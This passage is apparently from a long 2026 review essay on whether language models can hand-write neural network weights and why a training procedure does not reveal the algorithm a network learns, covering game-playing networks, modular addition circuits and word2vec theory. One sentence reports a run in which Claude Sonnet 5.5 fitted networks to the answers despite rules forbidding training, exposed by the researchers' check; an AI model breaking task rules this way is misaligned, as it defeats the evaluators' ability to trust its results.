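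Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that Takehi and colleagues present several techniques as if they were one ability. Astra wrote the weights of the MinAtar networks directly as numbers, but for Go it wrote Python code that generated them, as an engineer would. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, thinks that a smart human researcher could have done everything in the post. That seems right for the written networks, given what AdderBoard's entrants managed. Setting 20,486 weights would be tedious for a person, but not many of them turned out to matter.

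### The same strategy in ordinary code

Maier's main objection is that Takehi and colleagues never tested Astra's strategy as an ordinary program. Astra had worked out how to play and then written that strategy into weights, so its score might be due entirely to the strategy rather than the network.

Goworek and colleagues ran that test. They gave several models the same prompt twice, asking once for a Python program and once for weights. These are the average scores on the two games for which they have nearly complete results:

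| Model | Released | Breakout, code | Breakout, weights | Asterix, code | Asterix, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 31.5 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580.2 | 30.9 | 25.1 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 78.7 | 31.1 | 300.8 | 14.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626.1 | 112.0 | 74.1 | 45.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 695.7 | 456.9 | 127.0 | 66.2 |

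Programs written as ordinary code outscored networks with hand-written weights in every comparison. The individual scores are uncertain because each model wrote only one program per game. Opus 5.5's network score of 112.0 is also an average over three runs, two of which counted as zero because they ended before it had written any weights. The network it finished scored 336. Still, it is clear enough that the ability to write strong programs came before the ability to write strong networks. In July 2026, Opus 5 could write a strong Breakout program, but its network scored only 31. The improvement by September was in translating a strategy into weights.

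Models have also translated in the other direction, from network to program. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's Breakout network to two models, Opus 5.5 and Astra itself, and asked each to rewrite it in Python. The models had the weights and the game's source code and could do calculations on the weights, but they were told not to run the network on any input. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game situations tested. Over 1,000 games, the two programs and the network all averaged a score of 502.9.

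The programs are easy to follow because only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two of them track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Its weights are as large as 1,000, so its units are always either fully on or fully off, like conditions in code. The network ignores the bricks. A PPO-trained network of the same design uses nearly all its weights, and a typical weight is about 0.08.

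Networks that played badly could be translated just as exactly. The same two models turned Breakout networks written by Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.5 into Python that reproduced their play, including the mistakes. Opus 4.5's network scored 1. So even when a model fails to write a good network, it has still written a program.

### Games that nobody had published

Breakout is famous, and a good way to play it is common knowledge, so Lehmann tested whether models can also write networks for games that are new to them. The test used 20 kinds of puzzle game that had never been published. The model received each game's source code without the levels reserved for testing. It could submit up to four versions of its network, and after each of the first three it received the network's results on the other levels.

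Lehmann asked for three kinds of player. The first was a fixed network design with 57,289 weights, the second a network that the model designed itself, and the third a Python program. The four strongest models solved these shares of the reserved levels:

| Model | Fixed network | Network of its own design | Python program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43% | 84% | 100% |
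| GPT-6.1 Terra | 33% | 74% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 68% | 97% |

In the fixed network, the models' average fell from 89% on easy games to 27% on hard ones and 0% on the single very hard game, while their Python programs stayed above 95% throughout. Python has an advantage here because a program can search ahead without a fixed limit. Lehmann therefore also tested Python programs with the same limits on loops and size as the self-designed networks. These programs solved 91% of the levels, while the networks solved 79%. The remaining 12-point gap is a rough estimate of how much performance is lost by writing weights instead of code.

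Training the weights worked far less well than writing them on these games. When Lehmann trained the fixed network on the levels that the models had been allowed to see, it solved at most 11% of the reserved levels. Even on levels it had practised, its success rate fell from 92% to 13% when the shapes of the pieces and the layout of the board changed. The same change lowered the success rate of Astra's written networks by about one percentage point.

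As Lehmann says, the comparison is unfair, because the writers read the rules and the training procedure used only examples. When Lehmann trained the network on the reserved levels as well, it solved 90% of them, so the design was capable of good play. Under the rules, colours and shapes can change, and a writer who has read them can allow for changes that never appear in the examples, but nobody has a rule book of that kind for English.

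Trying to improve rough hand-written networks with training failed badly in these experiments. Random changes of one part in ten million to the weights of the fixed networks cut their success from 51% to 31%, and the first round of PPO cut it to 4%. This is partly because the written networks depend on weights that are exactly zero. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol could write more robust weights when Lehmann asked for them, but training ruined those too.

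The written networks were not faster either. A self-designed network needed 5 to 24 milliseconds per move on a graphics processor, while a Python program needed 0.8 milliseconds.

### Thirteen algorithms and four language tasks

Mehta and colleagues gave the writer of the network much more feedback. Their agent edits a file that defines a small transformer, tests it on 200 examples, reads the score, and repeats this 30 to 50 times. The rules forbid any training or fitting. The researchers could not enforce this in advance, so they checked afterwards by changing the examples and rerunning the agent's code. If the weights changed, the agent had computed them from the data. This check exposed one run in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 had fitted networks to the correct answers, and the researchers excluded that run.

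Thirteen of the tasks have exact algorithms. They include multiplying five-digit numbers, sorting digits, converting dates to a standard format and counting the edits that turn one string into another. Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each one twice, and all 26 networks got 100% on 2,000 new examples. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, did the same in 25 of 26 runs.

One of Opus 5.5's networks finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers with a version of Euclid's method. It replaces the two numbers with their difference and the smaller number, and repeats this until one number is zero. From 84 and 36 it gets 48 and 36, then 12 and 36, 24 and 12, 12 and 12, and finally 0 and 12, so the answer is 12. A block of three units does one step, and the network runs the block 1,000 times. That is enough for numbers of up to three digits, the only ones in the test.

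Opus 5.5 usually had an accurate network within the first tenth of its attempts and used the rest to shrink it. Its smallest fully accurate networks had a median of 166 weights, compared with 41,600 for Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 for Haiku 5.5. Opus 5.5, the strongest of the three models, was much better at expressing an algorithm with few weights, but not noticeably better at finding one that works.

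The other four tasks involve ordinary English, and the results were weaker. The TREC task is to classify questions by the kind of answer they call for: a person, a place, a number, a description, an abbreviation or some other thing. Opus 5.5's network classified 87.3% of 500 test questions correctly. It checks each question for about 400 hand-written keyword patterns, and if several match, the one with the highest priority determines the label. For example, "stands for" indicates an abbreviation, and "who" at the start of a question indicates a person. A "what is" question that matches nothing more specific is labeled "description", which is often wrong when the question is long.

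ULMFiT, a language network that Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder trained in 2018, got 96.4% on TREC. The written network, made eight years later, made about three and a half times as many mistakes. The comparison is rough, because Mehta and colleagues gave their networks only 80 characters of input.

The best network for judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative has 1,515 hand-written word patterns. An attention layer checks for a negating word such as "not" before each positive word and reverses the evidence if it finds one, so "not good" counts against the film. This rule doesn't cover "not bad", though one of the patterns might. Both this network and one that judges whether one sentence follows from another did much better than always giving the most common answer.

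On the fourth task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the written networks did worse than always answering "yes", which is right about two-thirds of the time. BERT, a trained language network from 2018, gets about 85%. Keywords probably help little here because the two sentences in a pair tend to share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing.

The networks stopped improving on language about three-quarters of the way through and stayed at around 190,000 weights. They are hand-written rule programs like those people built for decades, implemented as transformers, and they have the same weaknesses.

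### Rebuilding a network from 200 words

To measure how understandable the written networks are, Mehta and colleagues had Opus 5.5 read the code of the best network for each task and describe it in at most 200 words. A new session of the model then rebuilt the network from the description alone. They did this twice for each task.

The descriptions evidently conveyed each original network's particular method and not just its task. On the thirteen algorithmic tasks, the networks rebuilt from a description had on average 1.74 times as many weights as the original, whereas those built without one had 2,043 times as many. The rebuilt networks also all scored 100%, but this is weaker evidence because the model could write a perfect network for each task without a description.

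On the language tasks, the rebuilt networks lost about 1.4 points of accuracy. Their answers had a correlation of 0.74 with the original's, compared with 0.51 for networks built without a description.

A 200-word description can't list the sentiment network's 1,515 word patterns. The description of the TREC network likewise includes the rule that nouns for people, places and measures point to different answers, but not the nouns themselves. The new session supplied them from its knowledge of English, which it got from training. Even when asked for a TREC network without any description, it wrote lists of rules that filled 207 million weights and sometimes beat the original. So the test shows that a reader who already knows English can grasp how the network works from a short text, but a reader who doesn't would need the full list.

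### Handwritten digits

Recognising handwritten digits is a useful test because people do it easily but can't say exactly how. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network for this task in one reply, without seeing any images. Astra gave its networks detectors for strokes, bars and loops, and a second layer that compared the detectors' outputs with several hand-drawn versions of each digit. The networks got 50% of digits right on average. They recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s.

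Getting half the digits right is well above the 10% that guessing would give, so Astra did put some knowledge of digits into the weights. But a simple fitted program, which averages the training images of each digit and picks the average closest to a new image, got 82%. A trained network of the same design as Astra's got 96.7%.

Toumbourou allowed much more feedback, and the three networks that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote scored 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2%. The best run began with hand-drawn templates, which scored 71% and misclassified hundreds of 5s as 6s and 2s as 8s. Claude reached 83% on the eighteenth attempt and 89% on the thirty-first. The final 91.3% is about what ordinary training achieved after 50 small adjustments of the weights.

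Toumbourou compares the result to computer vision in the 1990s, when researchers designed the detectors by hand and fitted only the last step. Yann LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1998 that designing them was "a daunting task which, unfortunately, must be redone for each new problem". That objection is weaker now that a language model can redo the design. But most of the gain over the first templates came after Claude had begun to take numbers from the images, so 91% is a poor guide to how well weights can be written without such numbers.

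### Does the writer need an algorithm first?

Lehmann suggests that the pattern arises because the model first finds a rule-based solution and then expresses it in weights, so the network it writes is in effect a program. If that is right, writing weights can work only where writing a program would also work.

In Lehmann's tests, nine models attempted the 20 games. In all 19 combinations of model and game where the model's first attempt at the fixed network solved at least half of the reserved levels, its first Python program did too. The same was true of all 51 such combinations for self-designed networks. Where the program failed, the fixed networks solved only 2% of the levels and the self-designed networks only 6%.

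Lehmann points out that this doesn't prove the models start from a program, because weights may just be a harder format. A model that fails at a task in an easier format will usually fail in a harder one too, even if it doesn't translate between them. Astra's reasoning can't be checked either, because OpenAI keeps it hidden. The exact Python translations of the Breakout networks are stronger evidence, because they show that the finished networks contained programs, however the models wrote them. In five of the games, Lehmann also predicted what would go wrong if the parts of a network that its writer said did a particular job were removed, and then removed them. Of the 17 predictions, 14 were correct.

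Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables*, tests the hypothesis without supplying a rule. A language model receives a table of numbers, for example a few hundred rows with several measurements and a result, and writes every weight of a network that should predict the result for new rows. It is not allowed to run code or test the network. Because models may have memorised well-known tables, the important tests use artificial tables made for the study.

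When the result was a simple weighted sum of the measurements, the model's network matched the best possible one. On three of the harder tables, its predictions were as accurate as the random noise in the data allowed, and on two of those it beat every fitted competitor, including the same network trained by gradient descent. It failed on two tables where the pattern depended on a combination of columns, which the model had examined only one at a time. A second model solved one of those two. Another model predicted that its networks would be good, but they did worse than always predicting the average.

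So a model can sometimes find an algorithm in a small table without being given it or having learned it beforehand. But these patterns were simple enough to work out by reading, and the weights summarise the table, so the networks are fitted to data even though no program did the fitting.

The digit and TREC networks did much better than chance without a known algorithm, so I would slightly reword the hypothesis that success depends on having one.

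The writer of a network's weights must be able to state a method for the task, and the network performs as well as that method. Euclid's algorithm is a perfect method. A list of keywords for English questions and a set of drawings for handwritten digits are imperfect methods, so the networks built from them are imperfect too.

Trained networks have many layers that build on one another, and no one has yet written anything comparable. Mehta and colleagues had agents write programs that predict how the human visual cortex responds to photographs. The best program has 865 lines and computes 9,996 features of an image, such as edges, colour contrasts and the curvature of outlines. A regression fitted to brain recordings then weights the features. In the areas that process an image first, the program predicted responses as well as AlexNet, a trained network from 2012. In later areas, which respond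 to things like faces and buildings, its predictions had a correlation of 0.317 with the recordings, compared with 0.391 for AlexNet. The program still beat all seven older sets of hand-designed features. Mehta and colleagues think the gap with AlexNet exists because the written programs put many shallow calculations side by side, and they call writing deep hierarchies without training an open problem.

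Kim's language model is the closest attempt for general text, but it still depends on data. Its tables are filled with corpus statistics and then stay fixed, and it needs a trained network on top of them to make predictions.

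## Why the training procedure does not reveal the learned algorithm

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that modern AI systems are "grown, not crafted". In the book's online *Resources for Chapter 2*, they contrast these systems with "traditional handcrafted software". They also compare training with natural selection, which shaped humans by keeping whatever helped their ancestors reproduce. It left people with a taste for sweetness, which many now satisfy with sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares use the comparison mainly to argue that developers can't predict what an AI will want, but it also applies to the methods an AI learns. The rule of natural selection is simple, but no one could work out from it how an eye focuses.

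Researchers can observe all of training, which they can't do with evolution. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight, gradient and loss value, and repeat the experiment as often as they like. The obstacle, in their view, is "not opacity, but complexity".

Trott has mixed feelings about the metaphor. A gardener chooses the soil, the seeds and the amount of water but does not control how the plant grows, and developers similarly choose the text, the network design and the starting weights. Trott thinks this gets across quickly that people can create something without fully understanding it. But the metaphor does not convey what they fail to understand, or why. For that we need an argument, and it has four premises:

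1. The training procedure is generic. Karpathy's training loop, for example, runs unchanged on first names or on cities.
2. Most of what the finished network contains comes from the data.
3. More than one algorithm can fit the same data.
4. In general, the only known way to find out which weights training will produce is to run it.

The first two premises are enough to show that a reader who has only the code cannot work out the learned algorithm. If the run is exactly repeatable, the code, data and random seed together determine the result completely, so a reader who has all three lacks no information. But they can get the result only by running the whole training computation, which produces a list of weights and not a description of an algorithm.

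### How one network adds

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. With a modulus of 113 instead of 12, the answer to *a* + *b* is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. A programmer would write one line of code that adds the numbers and subtracts 113 if the result is 113 or more.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with a single block to add two numbers modulo 113. The network receives *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and has to predict the remainder when *a* + *b* is divided by 113. The training data contained 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The rest of the procedure was standard. It used a refinement of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001, 40,000 passes through the data, and weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. When Nanda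 and colleagues examined the weights, they found that the network had learned to compute the answer using trigonometry. Someone who knew only the training procedure might have expected it to add the numbers and take the remainder, as a programmer would, or to memorise a table of sums.

Imagine the numbers from 0 to *P* − 1 spaced evenly around a circle, where *P* is the modulus. The number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, with

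w = 2πk/P

The whole number *k* is the frequency. With *k* = 1 the numbers go around the circle once in their usual order, and with *k* = 2 they go around twice. The network's lookup table turns each number into the cosine and sine of its angle at several frequencies.

The attention and feed-forward layers then combine the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

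sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The result is the point on the circle for *a* + *b*. The network doesn't need a separate step for sums of *P* or more, because adding *P* to a number turns its angle by *k* full circles, back to the same point.

The last step gives every candidate answer *c* a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. If the modulus *P* is a prime such as 113, this happens only when *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *P*, so the right answer gets the highest score.

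Here is the calculation for 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7, where the answer is 2. With *k* = 1, each step around the circle is about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 becomes (−0.22, −0.97) and the number 4 becomes (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give

cos(w(5 + 4)) = (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sin(w(5 + 4)) = (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97

and (−0.22, 0.97) is the point for 2. The scores for two frequencies are:

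| Candidate *c* | Score, *k* = 1 | Score, *k* = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores highest, but only by 0.38. Adding the second raises the margin to 1.60, because wrong answers that score close to the right one at one frequency score much lower at the other. Adding frequencies matters much more with a modulus of 113, where a single frequency would give the nearest wrong answers a score of 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed in most detail sums the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), none of which were specified in the training script.

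### Checking the method against the weights

A formula might match a network's answers without describing how the network computes them, so Nanda and colleagues looked for the formula's parts inside the network. The lookup table for numbers could have used any of 56 frequencies, but only six were noticeably present, and later layers used five of those. When the researchers read off from the feed-forward layer the quantities that should equal cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), the formulas accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. Of the layer's 512 units, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency.

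The most convincing tests changed the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%. Replacing the output of the 433 units with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not change accuracy. The description fits the remaining 79 units less well, so it is incomplete, but it covers nearly everything that matters for the answers.

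The loss curve shows little of this. The network first memorised its training sums, and its accuracy on other sums stayed low until it jumped to nearly 100% after around 10,000 passes. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Once Nanda and colleagues knew what to look for, they could measure the trigonometric method separately, and they found that it had been forming since about pass 1,400. For about 8,000 passes, the loss on both the training sums and the unseen ones stayed flat while the method formed.

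Without weight decay or something similar, the networks only memorised the training data. The weight decay setting is visible in the training script, but it took experiments to find out what it does.

The data matter even more. Changing the plus sign in the script to a multiplication sign gives the network a different task, and the same procedure then produces a different method. In *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a transformer trained on modular multiplication first converts the numbers into logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition. With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

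| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Modulo 7, 5 is the fifth power of 3 and 4 is the fourth, so their product is the ninth power, because 5 + 4 = 9. The powers repeat every six steps, so the ninth equals the third, which is 6. Direct multiplication gives the same result, since 5 × 4 = 20, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7.

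Earlier researchers who examined these weights thought the method was less interpretable than the one for addition, because the network seemed to use all frequencies at once. They had looked for waves over the numbers in their ordinary order. If the numbers are arranged by their powers instead, only a few frequencies remain.

### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition also shows that a network can solve a task in more than one way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above the clock and reports a second method, the pizza, in transformers of a similar design.

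The pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint of the two inputs. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, as does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock, and all three midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. The network can therefore find the sum from the line the midpoint is on, or in practice from the pair of opposite slices it falls in.

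This has a weakness that the clock does not have. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The weakness is visible in the formulas for the scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks as the two inputs get closer to being opposite each other. With a modulus of 7 and *k* = 1, it is 0.90 for 5 + 4 and 0.22 for 5 + 1.

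Zhong and colleagues used the factor to tell the methods apart in networks that added modulo 59. They changed one network so that every token always received the same attention. When they isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula for 75%. The network got only 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because each circle worked poorly on some sums and the others compensated. A network that had ordinary attention and used the clock method got every sum right with three circles.

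The difference in attention explains much of why the networks learn different methods. The clock has to multiply the two inputs together, which an attention layer can do. The pizza needs only absolute values, which a feed-forward layer can easily compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with settings between constant and ordinary attention, and found a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock. In wider networks, the switch came closer to ordinary attention. Some networks seemed to mix the two methods, using some circles as clocks and others as pizzas.

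The networks in these experiments were trained in similar but not identical ways, so the experiments do not show that identical training can produce different algorithms. Someone who knows about the switch can use the attention setting and the width to make a good guess about which algorithm a network learned. But that knowledge comes from training hundreds of networks and examining their internals, not from reading the code.

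Even so, the guess would often be wrong, because many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed a strict test for having their numbers on circles, and for networks with two to four layers the share was 6% to 12%. Some of the others had arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of those methods for later. (*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks (2025)* treats clocks and pizzas as versions of one more abstract algorithm, so how many methods there are depends partly on how finely one describes them.)

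### The same recipe with another seed

The cleanest way to test whether one training procedure can produce different algorithms in language models is to change only the random seed. *PolyPythias* found that models trained this way reach similar losses, but some of their behaviour differs a lot.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen took one pretrained BERT network and further trained 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first.

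The networks at the bottom of that range had presumably learned something close to "if the words are the same, the answer is yes". That rule works on most of the training data, as does a better one that takes word order into account. The data did not determine which rule a network would learn, and no one could have predicted from the training script which seeds would produce the better rule.

Looking inside networks gives less clear results. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds and found that only 1% to 5% of units had a counterpart in the other models that responded to the same text. But two networks can carry out the same algorithm with differently arranged units, just as two modular adders can use different frequencies. So although the figure is good evidence that the weights depend on the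 seed, we can infer little from it about the algorithms.

### What the hardness theorems cover

The premise that training has no general shortcut rests partly on the fact that nobody has found one. Two theorems from computer science are also relevant, though each covers less than its title might suggest.

Gradient descent stops where the slope is zero, or at the edge of the permitted region if the slope leads out of it. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2021), John Fearnley, Paul Goldberg, Alexandros Hollender and Rahul Savani studied how hard it is to find such a point by any method, for a smooth function of just two variables on a square. They proved that this is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD ∩ PLS. Every problem in this class has a solution, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one, and most theorists doubt that such a method exists.

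The theorem concerns the worst case, which includes functions built to be difficult, and a language model's loss may be much easier. The difficulty also appears only at very high precision, and gradient descent is fast enough for a rough answer. Finally, the theorem is about finding any point where gradient descent would stop, whereas predicting a training run requires finding the particular weights it reaches from its own starting weights, often before it stops. The theorem makes a shortcut that works in every case unlikely, but it leaves open whether one exists for transformers trained on English.

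Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in *On the Universality of Deep Learning* (2020) that if some efficient algorithm can learn a certain kind of function from examples, then a neural network trained by gradient descent, one example at a time, can learn it efficiently too. Their proof builds a network whose training steps carry out the other algorithm's calculations. Knowing only that a network was trained by gradient descent therefore rules out almost nothing about what it learned or how it learned it.

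That result supports the premise that the procedure is generic, but only for the update rule. Abbe and Sandon's network is not a transformer, and its starting weights are specially designed, whereas real training starts from random ones. Anyone who understood the designed weights could tell from them which learning algorithm the network would imitate. Abbe and Sandon also showed that the guarantee fails when each step averages the slopes over a large enough batch of examples. Their theorem describes what gradient descent can do in a network made for it, so it does not establish what gradient descent tends to do in a language model.

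### Cases where the result can be calculated

Sometimes there is a shortcut, and the simplest case is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Take the points (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5). Gradient descent could find the best line in many small steps, but a formula gives it at once:

slope = Σ(x − mean x)(y − mean y) ÷ Σ(x − mean x)²

The means of x and y are 2 and 3.33, so the slope is (1.33 + 0 + 1.67) ÷ 2 = 1.5, and the line crosses the vertical axis at 3.33 − 1.5 × 2 = 0.33. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate approaches the same line from any starting weights. The learned algorithm is also known in advance, because the model can only multiply its input by the slope and add a constant. For linear regression, someone who has the procedure and the data can work out the result without running the training.

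The review model in the first section is an intermediate case. Its starting weights don't affect the final result either, but in general no formula gives the weights that minimize its loss, so someone has to run the training steps to find them.

Word2vec is a more surprising case, because it learns from ordinary text. Google researchers introduced it in 2013. It gives each word a vector by training a very simple network to predict which words appear near each other. The vectors can complete analogies, although nobody trained them to do this. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen".

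In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg worked out what this training aims at. As *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022) recounts, they set the slope of the loss to zero and solved for the weights. Apart from a constant, the loss is lowest when the product of two words' vectors equals

log(P(i, j) ÷ (P(i) × P(j)))

where P(i, j) is how often words *i* and *j* appear near each other, and P(i) × P(j) is how often they would do so by chance. Suppose chance would put "strong" near "tea" in 0.02% of cases, and the true figure is 0.1%. The ratio is 5, so the product of the two vectors should be log 5, or 1.61.

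Vectors of 200 numbers are too short to satisfy this for all of the roughly 50 million pairs of words in a vocabulary of 10,000. Training therefore reaches a compromise, and Levy and Goldberg's result doesn't determine which one. The closest overall fit to the table of logarithms is a bad guess, because pairs that almost never occur together have large negative logarithms, and that fit mostly reduces the errors on those pairs.

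Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, solved a close relative of word2vec completely. They replaced its loss with a simpler approximation and gave the word pairs particular weightings. The target for each pair then becomes

(P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)) ÷ ½(P(i, j) + P(i)P(j))

which always lies between −2 and 2. For "strong" and "tea" it is (0.1 − 0.02) ÷ 0.06 = 1.33. With small starting weights, training picks out the strongest pattern in this table first, then the next strongest, and continues until the vectors have no room left. A standard calculation from linear algebra finds the same patterns directly. On Wikipedia the first three correspond to biography, government and geography.

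They tested the vectors on a standard set of analogies, using 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia:

| How the vectors were made | Analogies completed |
|---|---|
| Training word2vec | 68.0% |
| Training the simplified version | 65.1% |
| Calculating from the new table, no training | 66.3% |
| Calculating from the logarithms, negative values set to zero | 50.6% |
| Calculating from the logarithms | 8.4% |

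The calculation took about ten minutes on one ordinary graphics card. For this model, at least, someone can predict what the network will learn and in what order, and explain why, without running gradient descent. The premise that the training has to be run is therefore false here, but the premise about the data still holds, because every number in the table is a statistic of the corpus, and the same formula gives different vectors for another corpus.

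Theory now also covers modular addition, in networks simpler than a transformer. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts that training will sort the units of a two-layer network by frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains which frequency each unit ends up with. A unit's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. These frequencies compete during training, and the one that starts out strong, with its input and output waves well aligned, grows exponentially faster than the others and wins. He, Wang and colleagues compare this to a lottery in which the random starting weights are the tickets.

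From the starting weights alone, someone could predict much of what a two-layer network will look like after training. The proofs assume small starting weights, mostly use squaring instead of ReLU, and cover training on every possible sum. These explanations also came after Nanda and colleagues had found the waves in a trained network, so the theorists already knew what they had to explain.

### How far the theory reaches towards transformers

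Language models arrange some words in strikingly regular ways. Their vectors for the twelve months, for example, form a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived this shape from the text. How often two months appear together depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so March and May behave much like August and October. If that holds exactly, the mathematics of word vectors gives each month a set of cosines and sines, and the two strongest components place the months on a circle. Weaker components at higher frequencies add ripples. If *n* is the number of waves per year, the size of each component is

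√(2σ ÷ (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ measures how quickly the association between months fades with distance. With σ = 1, the first ripple is about half the size of the main circle.

The predicted shapes closely match both simple word vectors and the internal vectors of large language models. The shapes remain even when the researchers delete every sentence that mentions two months together, because so many other words depend on the season. The theory thus predicts a property of large models from statistics of their text, which suggests that some of what they learn doesn't depend on the seed. However, it predicts how the models store months, not what they do with them. A circle would suit the clock method for a question like "What is five months after November?", but the theory doesn't determine whether a model uses the circle that way.

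Predicting the weights themselves is harder. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, found formulas for the weights of transformers that have attention layers but no feed-forward layers. The formulas apply early in training and use only statistics of the text. For the output table, which turns vectors into scores for the next word, the weight from word *i* to word *j* is approximately

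steps × learning rate × P(i) × (P(j after i) − 1/V)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. In other words, the network begins by learning which word tends to follow which. The other tables combine this with two further statistics: which words can stand in for each other, such as "car" and "truck", and which words tend to appear earlier in the same text, such as "pond" before "fish".

For the three-layer network tested, with texts of 200 words and a learning rate of 0.005, the theorem's guarantee covers only the first five steps. In practice the formulas stayed accurate for much longer. Even with a learning rate ten times higher, the similarity between the predicted and actual weights was at least 0.9 after 30 passes through the data and above 0.7 after 100, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. By then the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. This means that the typical probability of the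 right word had risen from 1 in 3,000, which is blind guessing with this vocabulary, to about 1 in 210, which is still too low for the network to hold a conversation.

Im and colleagues also compared their formulas with Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary language model with 1.4 billion weights whose developers published copies from many stages of training. Because its design is different, they compared patterns of association between words instead of comparing the weights directly. The match was very strong early in training, when the model could do the least. The model then diverged from the formulas, beginning with its earlier layers, as it learned more than simple associations.

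Larger claims about solved networks usually depend on removing what makes networks powerful. If a network is made extremely wide in a certain way, its weights barely change as it trains, and the problem reduces to a form of linear regression with an exact solution. But such a network keeps the random internal features it started with and typically needs more examples than a real one. Removing nonlinear steps such as ReLU also makes the mathematics manageable in some cases, but the known exact solutions for two layers still require a particular loss, unrelated inputs and small starting weights, according to *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025). For networks with neither simplification, Simon and colleagues list a growing number of solved examples, each capturing one aspect of learning, and write that "no unified framework has emerged".

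Simon and colleagues are nevertheless optimistic. They expect a theory resembling physics that would predict overall quantities, such as how the loss falls as a network grows. They think tracking the individual weights of a practical system is nearly hopeless. They look to researchers who study the internals of trained networks to find the particular mechanisms, and they compare that work to biology.

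## What counts as understanding a learned algorithm

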